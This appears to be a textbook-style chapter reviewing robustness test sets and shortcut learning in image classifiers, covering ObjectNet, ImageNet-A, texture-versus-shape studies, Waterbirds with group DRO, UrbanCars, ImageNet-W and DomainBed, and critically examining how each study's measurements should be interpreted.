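The studies of ImageNetV2 have not identified a cue that models rely on, like the hospital or the metal markers in the X-ray experiments. Selection frequency indicates which images are hard for models, but not why. Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, unusual poses and photographic filters such as sepia as possible causes. Models could be using a shortcut, for instance a typical background that is present in clear images and missing from unclear ones. Alternatively, they may be worse than people at recognising small or oddly placed objects.

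Both test sets use images from the same website and period, and the same labelling task, so they are far more alike than data from two hospitals or two camera locations. Models still lose more than ten points between them, which shows how much a test score can depend on which correctly labelled images the test's makers keep.

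## ObjectNet, drawings and other new images of ImageNet's classes

Unlike ImageNetV2, four other test sets from 2019 and 2020 were designed to show ImageNet's classes differently from ImageNet itself. One contains household objects in unusual positions, one contains drawings, one contains artistic renditions, and one contains photographs that a standard network misclassifies.

### Photographs taken to order

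Photographs on Flickr mostly show objects the right way up and in their usual places, so a network could learn to recognise a kettle partly by the kitchen around it. To weaken such links, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. They told workers which room to use (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), which viewpoint to photograph from (above, the side or 45 degrees) and which of 50 rotations to give the object, all chosen at random.

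Example pictures might have led the workers to choose a particular kind of chair or teapot, so their phones showed an animated box instead. The box had labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and turned into the required position. It then appeared over the camera's view as a guide. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees.

Workers sent in 95,824 pictures, 5,982 workers in all, and the researchers kept 50,000 pictures from 313 classes. About 23% of the pictures sent in showed a screen instead of a real object, and another common fault was that many workers at one site had used the same backgrounds. Reviewers rejected only clear violations, so that the set would not contain only easy pictures. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images.

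ImageNet includes 113 of ObjectNet's classes. On these, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152, for example, was right on only 29% of the ObjectNet pictures. In a small pilot, seven people named the objects in each picture and were right about 95% of the time.

### What each control contributed

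ObjectNet's backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints were set at random, so comparing pictures within it comes close to an experiment. Barbu and colleagues found that ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They conclude that these three controls explain much of the loss of accuracy on ObjectNet, and that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level in the better settings.

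Their method overestimates these gaps. They ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each class and then averaged over the classes, which produces a gap even if the setting has no effect. The average class has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. If a network recognises a class 29% of the time in every room, its measured accuracy will still vary between rooms by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Accuracy in the best of four rooms will then be about 15 points higher than in the worst, on average. Classes with very high or low accuracy would show smaller gaps, so chance may not explain all of the 15 points for background. Ranking the rooms on half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half would remove the bias.

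The three gaps also can't be added up to explain the loss, because each compares the best setting with the worst, while the overall ObjectNet score is an average over all settings. If the settings were evenly spaced and their effects simply added, moving from the average to the best would gain half of each gap, or 25 points in total, leaving 15 to 20 points of the loss unexplained.

Even if rotation or viewpoint does affect accuracy, the cause may not be a shortcut. A network that fails on an upside-down chair may have relied on the usual pose, but a plate seen edge-on shows less of the shape that people would use to recognise it. People consistently mislabelled some pictures with viewpoints like this. Changing the room is a more promising test for a shortcut, although a different room can also have different lighting and clutter, which the instructions did not control.

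Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, and to 50% with 64. Earlier research had found an average gain of about 37 points from 8 pictures per class on 11 other datasets. Barbu and colleagues take the smaller gain as evidence that the difficulty lies in the controls. It suggests that the pictures remain hard for the network's existing features, but clutter or poor lighting could produce the same result.

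### Cropping the objects

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks were trained on ImageNet pictures, which mostly show one object close up, and then tested on whole scenes. Borji thought ObjectNet was more cluttered than ImageNet, but had not counted the objects. Barbu and colleagues, however, describe ObjectNet's objects as centred and rarely hidden, and many of its backgrounds as fairly uncluttered.

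Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the 113 shared classes and ran six networks on the crops. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores on whole pictures, and 20 to 30 points higher than the scores he got by running the same code on whole pictures. The second comparison is fairer because only the cropping differed, but his scores on whole pictures were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average over several altered copies of each picture. The networks in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also did clearly better on crops made with Borji's boxes.

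In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), an extended version of the study, Borji estimates that even a 30-point gain over the published scores would leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

Cropping removes background and enlarges the object, as it did with the wildlife pictures. It also removes other objects, and standard accuracy counts it as a mistake if the network names one of those. Cropping raised accuracy on bananas from 27% to 70%, and any of these changes could have contributed. Scoring every correct answer, as Shankar and colleagues did for ImageNetV2, would have required a list of all the objects in each picture, which ObjectNet did not have.

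Borji also found wrong labels, including on pictures of a pillow, a skirt and a tray. He found some classes hard to tell apart, such as padlocks and combination locks, and some objects hard to recognise at all. He gives examples but no count, so his study can't show how many points of accuracy models lose because of the labels. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) kept ObjectNet among their test sets in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* despite these problems, because a substantial drop in accuracy remained.

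### Drawings and artistic renditions

The other three sets came from existing pictures. The early results below are for different networks and numbers of classes, so they do not show which set is hardest.

| Test set | Pictures | ImageNet classes | How the pictures differ | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 | 1,000 | Drawings | AlexNet, 12.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | Best network trained only on ImageNet, 57.8% |
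| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that two networks got wrong | A newly trained ResNet-50, 2.2% |

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test whether networks recognise an object's overall structure. Wang and colleagues suspected that networks rely too much on small patches of colour and texture, which can predict the label without showing what the object is. Their training method adds small classifiers that predict the label from individual patches, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail.

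The method raised AlexNet's accuracy on drawings only from 12.0% to 13.1%, while an ordinary AlexNet scores about 56.5% on ImageNet's validation photographs. A drawing usually lacks texture, colour and background, so the loss of more than 40 points could come from the network's reliance on any of them. Drawings also simplify an object's shape, so a network that relied only on shape might lose accuracy too.

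*Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) passed training photographs through random filters, which alter texture and colour but largely preserve shapes. An AlexNet trained this way scored 18.1% on the drawings, compared with 10.3% for one trained on ordinary photographs. Reliance on texture or colour therefore probably causes part of the drop in accuracy on drawings.

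ImageNet-R has a wider range of styles. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) describes how the dataset's makers searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and had workers select the pictures that showed the object. They chose 200 classes that artists often depict, such as strawberries, and avoided classes that are hard to distinguish in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Of the networks Taori and colleagues tested, the best one trained only on ImageNet scored 57.8%. Some networks trained on far more pictures did better, but those pictures may have included renditions.

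*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) says that ImageNet-R emphasises shape over texture. A low score could therefore indicate reliance on texture, but the score averages over images that differ from ordinary photographs in other ways too. A painting may keep the usual colours and background, a bronze sculpture changes the colour and material, and a cartoon can also distort the shape. Images that pair the shape of one object with the texture of another provide a more direct test of reliance on texture.

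### Photographs that one network got wrong

ImageNet-A consists of unedited photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) selected them in *Natural Adversarial Examples* by adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. They downloaded photographs from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where people share and label wildlife photographs, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.

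For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 pictures, and 8,925 remained after the filter. A limit on how often the same mistake could appear reduced these to 1,452. The researchers then chose 80 by hand, looking for clear pictures of a single class. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the finished set correctly.

A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary networks usually score at least 90% on ImageNet's own pictures of the same 200 classes. The network would not necessarily fail on nearly all new photographs from these websites, because the test set contains only pictures that passed the filter, and only 11% of the dragonfly pictures did.

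Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described several likely shortcuts. Networks seemed to associate wood with nails, snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Changing the colours of one picture that a network had wrongly called a banana corrected the answer, which is direct evidence that colour contributed to that mistake. Other mistakes are harder to trace to a particular cue, such as predictions of a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel for pictures of a swimming alligator.

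The researchers present the filter as a way to remove pictures that a model can classify from simple spurious cues. It removes those, but also every picture that ResNet-50 recognised by the intended rule. The remaining failures may come from a misleading background, an unusual pose, a small object or something else, and the score does not show which.

### How the filter bends the curve

Networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose linearly with their accuracy on ImageNet, but Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the relationship for ImageNet-A. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

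Filtering can produce this bend. Suppose a filtering network classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the other 100 become the test set.

| Network | Correct out of all 1,000 | Correct out of the 100 kept |
|---|---|---|
| The filtering network | 900 | 0 |
| Weaker, finds the same pictures hard | 800 | 0 |
| Stronger, finds the same pictures hard | 950 | 50 |
| Equally accurate, with unrelated mistakes | 900 | About 90 |

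If all networks find the same pictures hard, a weaker network fails on everything that the filtering network failed on. A stronger one gets some of those pictures right, and each further point of accuracy on the full collection is worth many points on the filtered set. Writing f for the filtering network's accuracy on all the photographs and a for another network's, the score on the filtered set is

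filtered accuracy = (a − f) / (1 − f) when a is above f, and 0 otherwise.

With f at 90%, each point above 90% adds 10 points to the filtered score. Real networks do not rank pictures by difficulty in exactly the same order, and ImageNet-A's photographs come from a different pool than ImageNet's. But the formula produces both the flat part of the curve and roughly the right slope without assuming that any network is especially robust.

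The size of the drop is hard to interpret because it depends on how closely a network's mistakes match those of the filtering network. As the last row of the table shows, two networks can be equally accurate on the full collection, yet one can score 0% on the filtered set and the other about 90%. Most early networks did very badly on ImageNet-A, including several with designs different from ResNet-50's. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion that the networks share weaknesses, but it doesn't show how common those weaknesses are in ordinary photographs.

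Scores on a filtered set can also rise quickly once a different kind of model appears. A version of DeiT, which uses a transformer instead of convolutions, reached 28.2% on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language. When SWAG, a filtered test of common sense, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

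ImageNet-A is a poor test of small improvements in networks near ResNet-50's level, because the curve is flat there. Training on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which makes texture less useful, raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. AlexNet trained on such pictures scored 17.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 10% to 12% for ordinary versions. Texture may matter less for the mistakes in ImageNet-A than for drawings, but ImageNet-A was also filtered to keep ResNet-50's worst failures, which could hide a real improvement.

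## Images edited so that two cues disagree

Drawings differ from photographs in texture, colour and background all at once. Researchers can separate these cues better by editing photographs. They either change one cue and leave the others nearly unchanged, or combine cues from two classes in one image and check which class the network predicts.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each class. An animal's texture was usually a patch of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object such as a bottle, they used a picture crowded with bottles. They kept only original pictures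 that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so every network could recognise the object and texture pictures separately.

Style transfer merged two pictures into each test image by changing an image step by step until it had the layout of one picture and the fine patterns of the other. There were five images for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class, or 1,280 in total. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same class.

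Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network names the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 60 and something else in the other 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%.

| | Shape | Texture |
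|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The measure excludes answers that match neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues say in a footnote that a substantial share of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise, and the percentages do not show how often either failed.

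They had also tested networks on black silhouettes and line drawings, which remove texture altogether. The networks were much less accurate than people, but such pictures look so unlike photographs that the networks could have failed for reasons other than the missing texture.

Different training can reverse the bias toward texture. The researchers created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design does not force it to rely on texture.

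The table shows how often the right class was among a network's five best guesses. The last row is for a version of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on repainted pictures | Trained and tested on repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% |
| Small patches only | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% |

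Tiny patches are enough for a fairly high score on ImageNet, so ordinary training does little to make a network learn an object's whole shape. Relying on these patches is a shortcut that fails on the repainted pictures.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. They argue that the conflict images favoured texture because style transfer spread it over the whole picture, including the background. The added texture also carried colour and fragments of shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each class, which may have steered them towards shape. A network could also follow texture when the two cues disagree, yet still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph.

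In their own experiment, they weakened one cue at a time. For shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to also disrupt the shape of parts. For texture, they used a filter that smooths small variations but keeps strong edges. For colour, they converted the pictures to grey. Twenty people and 12 networks classified versions of 800 ImageNet pictures. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

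| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling the pieces of an image leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have remained accurate on the 6 by 6 grid. But the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, the contours of an object's parts.

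The comparison between shuffling and smoothing is uneven, though. In the study's measurements on ImageNet pictures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Networks might have lost much more accuracy if smoothing had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces, which could themselves mislead a network. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In further tests they weakened two cues at a time, and networks did best when only shape was left intact, which supports their conclusion.

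The disagreement is partly about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture crowded with bottles as a texture, but each small bottle has an outline, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies on small structures and is less sensitive than people are to how those structures fit together. In both studies, training also matters a great deal. For example, a modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept under the 6 by 6 shuffle.

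Texture can be an appropriate cue. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied on texture more than networks trained on everyday photographs did. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so a person might also use texture to recognize them.

### Objects on other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested how much image models rely on the background. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, to make ImageNet-9, which has 450 test pictures per class. They cut out the objects with a segmentation program, removed the bad cut-outs by hand, and pasted the rest onto backgrounds from other pictures.

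Pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background, either of which could lower accuracy. The researchers therefore compared two edited versions of the test set. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another picture of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand, it comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Both versions have the same kinds of editing faults, so the difference in accuracy, which they call the background gap, measures the effect of the background's class. The table shows why this control matters, with results for a network that was 77.6% accurate on the full ImageNet task.

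| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% |

Comparing Mixed-Rand with the originals overstates the effect of the background. The network lost 19.9 points on Mixed-Rand, but it lost 13.9 of those even when the new background came from the right class, which leaves a background gap of 6.0 points. The gap was between 6 and 14 points across the networks trained on ImageNet, and between 13 and 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training pictures explained much of this difference.

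Some of their other figures lack this control. They report that networks trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. This figure counts pictures that a network classified correctly in the original but not in Mixed-Rand, so it includes mistakes that the editing caused. They also found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class. That is a worst case from a search over many backgrounds, so it is a poor guide to how often a network would fail on an ordinary new photograph.

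Backgrounds carry a lot of information. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the size of the hole left by the object, since a network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on the backgrounds. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone, but their background gaps tended to be smaller, so using the background better did not make them more dependent on it.

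Training on Mixed-Rand pictures, whose backgrounds are unrelated to their labels, raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points. It also lowered accuracy on the original pictures, where the background is a useful cue.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

ImageNet-9 tests for a correlation that was already in the photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) deliberately created a correlation between bird and background to make the Waterbirds dataset. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each onto a picture of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Hermann and colleagues later used this dataset to vary how reliably the background indicated the kind of bird.

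The label and the background together define four groups. The training set has 4,795 pictures, including 56 of waterbirds on land. The other counts below follow approximately from those two numbers and the 95% rule.

| Group | Training pictures | Share | A rule that follows the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | About 3,490 | 73% | Right |
| Waterbird on water | About 1,060 | 22% | Right |
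| Landbird on water | About 180 | 4% | Wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | Wrong |

In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, which gives enough pictures to score the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. The average weights the four groups by their shares of the training set, so it estimates accuracy on new pictures from the same source. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

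A rule that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average can stay high because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of it, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers it by only about half a percentage point.

This network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Because there were so few of these, it could memorise each one without learning to recognise waterbirds on other forest backgrounds.

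Worst-group accuracy can reflect class imbalance as well as reliance on the background. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in training, so a network may default to "landbird" in uncertain cases, whatever the background. Comparing accuracy for waterbirds on land and on water would separate the two effects, because the label is the same in both groups.

### Training for the worst group

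Sagawa and colleagues used the groups in training as well. Ordinary training (ERM) lowers the average loss, or error, over all pictures. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) lowers the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise, over all settings of the network, the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

The procedure gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it takes some training pictures from one group, multiplies that group's weight by e^(step size × loss), and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to that group's weight. With four equal weights, a step size of 0.1 and a loss of 2 on a picture of a waterbird on land, that group's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.29 and the others fall to 0.24. Groups whose losses stay high come to have the most influence on training.

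This has little effect if the network can memorise every training picture, because the loss is then near zero for every group and both objectives are satisfied. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the networks could fit the training data, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping after one pass through the training set.

| Training on Waterbirds | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
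|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Limiting how closely the network fit the training data made ERM much worse on the worst group. A network that can't fit every picture must get some wrong, and errors on a tiny group raise the average loss least. Group DRO gives these errors more weight. A further adjustment puts extra emphasis on small groups because they are easiest to overfit. It raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

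Much of the benefit comes from showing the network rare groups more often. In a separate comparison with tuned settings, sampling all four groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM.

Retraining only the last layer takes less computation. The earlier layers of a network turn a picture into features, and the last layer weighs those features to choose a class. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps the features fixed and refits the last layer on data in which the groups are balanced. Alavi (2026) reran several methods on Waterbirds in *Peel, Don't Whack* and got a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% with ERM, 86.3% with group DRO and 92.2% with DFR. The ordinary network must therefore have had features that described the bird well, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

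Refitting the last layer can't recover features that the network never learned. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added cues, including a coloured border and a tint. DFR, which refits only the last layer, reached 43.6% accuracy on the worst group. A method that retrained the whole network on pictures with the added cues randomised reached 71.3%.

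Group DRO and DFR both need group labels, so someone has to identify the cue first, but the labels can be imperfect. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair, which was much rarer among the men. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% when they gave it each person's recorded gender, and 78.9% when they instead gave it labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes. ERM reached 37.8%.

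### Two shortcuts in one picture

Real photographs contain many possible shortcuts, and a method that stops a model from using one may not stop it from using the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study this. Each picture shows a car in the middle, a second object to its right and a background. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background and the second object each independently match the car's type 95% of the time.

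| Background | Second object | Share of training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches | 90.25% |
| Does not match | Matches | 4.75% |
| Matches | Does not match | 4.75% |
| Does not match | Does not match | 0.25% |

The worst group is usually one in which neither cue matches, so worst-group accuracy can't show which cue a network depends on. Li and colleagues therefore report how far accuracy falls below the in-distribution average when only the background is mismatched, when only the object is, and when both are.

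They found that many methods for removing shortcuts reduced a network's reliance on one cue but increased its reliance on the other. They compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. One such method, JTT, trains a second time with more weight on the pictures that a first network got wrong. In Alavi's reruns, JTT closed the gap for the background, but accuracy was 16.4 points below average when only the object was wrong.

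Alavi offers an explanation that doesn't require the network to rely more on the remaining cue. In a simplified model whose cues err independently, ordinary training gives each cue a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cue is right. Suppose the shape of the car is right 80% of the time, and the background and the object are each right 95% of the time. The weights are then 1.4 for shape and 2.9 for each of the others. For a car whose shape points to the correct class, the classifier adds the weights of the cues that agree with that class and subtracts the weights of those that don't. It is right if the total is positive.

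| Background | Object | Total, ordinary training | Total, background made uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Misleading | Helpful | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Helpful | Misleading | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Misleading | Misleading | −4.5 | −1.6 |

Removing the background's influence changes the third row from right to wrong, because a helpful background no longer offsets the misleading object. The object's weight stays at 2.9, so a wider gap for one cue is weak evidence that the network relies on that cue more than before. The lowest total still improves, from −4.5 to −1.6, and every group would be classified correctly if shape outweighed the remaining shortcuts.

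Alavi tested this on bird pictures with two cues, the background and a faint watermark. Making only the background uninformative lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. The same change raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and making both cues uninformative raised it to 98.2%. The results are from a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses using AI tools to help develop the theory, draft the proofs and write the code, so an independent replication would be valuable.

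### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had added deliberately. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. To test whether networks use the watermark, they put a transparent one on all 50,000 validation pictures and called the result ImageNet-W. The added text repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", so it differs from the training watermarks.

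ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%. The rise is strong evidence of a shortcut, since covering part of a picture should normally make the object harder to recognise.

The overall accuracy loss of 26.7 points is less clear evidence of a shortcut. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the added errors were probably other labels. The watermark may have caused those errors by hiding or distorting parts of the objects.

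The same caution applies to CLIP. When a watermark was added to the test pictures, one version's accuracy fell by 4.4 points overall but rose by 12 on cartons. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP uses the shortcut too. They also found watermarked cartons in a large web collection used to train some versions. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the 12-point gain amounts to six pictures, and this version's average probability of "carton" over all the classes rose by 0.01 points.

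ImageNet-W also gives mixed evidence on whether reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which relies less on texture, gained 52 points of accuracy on watermarked cartons, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. But across all classes, its predicted probability of "carton" rose by 4.9 points, less than the ordinary network's.

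### Unnatural pictures and unsuspected cues

All these tests use pictures that no camera would have taken, and the editing itself can lower accuracy. One network lost 13.9 points on ImageNet-9 even when the new background was of the right class. Comparing two edited versions solves part of this problem. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds, so that its control doesn't depend on a single artificial background. Unedited photographs of animals on unusual backgrounds avoid pasting, but they can differ in more than the background.

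This objection applies less to Waterbirds, because its training pictures are edited in the same way as its test pictures, so a network can't fail on waterbirds on land just because pasted birds are new to it. But the dataset shows only that a network will learn a strong correlation that researchers added, not how often unedited photographs contain one.

Editing programs can also change the wrong part of an image. Alavi simulated this by replacing the bird in some of the training pictures and keeping the old label. When training made only the background uninformative, faulty edits at a rate of 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Image generators more often left the cue unchanged. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background.

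Edited images also test only the cues that someone thought to edit. ImageNet had been in use for 13 years when Li and colleagues described the watermark, and none of the tests for texture or background would have revealed it.

Alavi's method tries to automatically find cues that a network may rely on. It compares pictures the network gets wrong with pictures it classifies confidently, uses language models to describe the differences, and then edits each suspected cue to see whether the network's output changes. It identified the background and the watermark in the bird pictures, and both cues in UrbanCars. However, it could choose its edits from a library made for those benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 94.1% with the library, 72.0% with generated edits, and 20.0% for ERM. Generated edits brought no improvement on CelebA.

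Even a perfect search of the training data could not identify every shortcut without outside knowledge. Alavi points out that two causal explanations can account for exactly the same training data but imply that different cues will remain reliable elsewhere.

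## DomainBed: training on several sources and testing on another

Images from several sources can supply some of the outside knowledge that a single training set lacks. If grass appears with cows in one photo collection but not in another, a developer who has both can tell that grass is an unreliable cue. Researchers call a source a "domain", and they use "domain generalisation" to mean training on one or more domains and testing on one not seen in training.

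DomainBed is a suite of seven image datasets, with shared code, for comparing methods of training a model on several sources so that it works on another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) used it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* to compare 13 specialised methods with ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). ERM did about as well as the best specialised method.

### Three styles for training, a fourth for the test

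The best-known dataset in the suite is PACS, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. PACS is named after the photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches it contains, and has 9,991 pictures in seven classes (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people). Li and colleagues thought that earlier tests, which used only photographs, were too easy. They also argued that sketches are a more realistic case for domain generalisation, because there may be too few to train on.

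In leave-one-source-out testing, researchers train a network on three of the styles and test it on the fourth. They do this once for each test style and average the four accuracies. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ERM scored 97.2% on photos, 84.7% on paintings, 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches, for an average of 85.5%.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the loss comes from the new style by comparing networks trained on the other three styles with networks trained on the test style. The average drop was 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS, an older dataset of photographs.

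Ordinary training was already hard to beat in 2017. Li and colleagues' method divides a network's weights into a part that all the styles share and a part specific to each style. It averaged 69.2% accuracy on PACS, compared with about 67% for the same kind of network trained on the pooled pictures. On VLCS, the two scored within 0.1 points of each other.

VLCS has 10,729 photographs in five classes from PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09, four of the collections that Torralba and Efros compared. Office-Home has 15,588 pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object, divided into art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. DomainNet has 586,575 pictures in 345 classes and six styles, including infographics and quick doodles. The other three datasets in DomainBed are Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, which contain handwritten digits, and a set of pictures from four of the Terra Incognita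 cameras.

### Cues that work in every source

Many specialised methods assume that a cue is less likely to be a shortcut if it predicts the label equally well in every training source. In the cow example, shape predicted the label correctly for 80% of images everywhere, while the background did so for 95% at home, 50% in source A and 90% in source B.

Pooling the sources is sometimes enough to stop ERM from relying on the background. In an equal mixture of home and source A images, the background predicts the correct label only 72.5% of the time, so ERM would rely on shape instead. In a mixture of home and source B images, the background predicts it 92.5% of the time, and ERM would still rely on the background.

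Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to reject the background in the second case too. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were among the co-authors. The method splits a network into a part Φ that turns an image into features and a final classifier w that turns the features into a label. Writing R_e for the average error on training source e, the objective is

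minimise, over Φ and w, the sum over sources e of R_e(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on the features Φ in every source e

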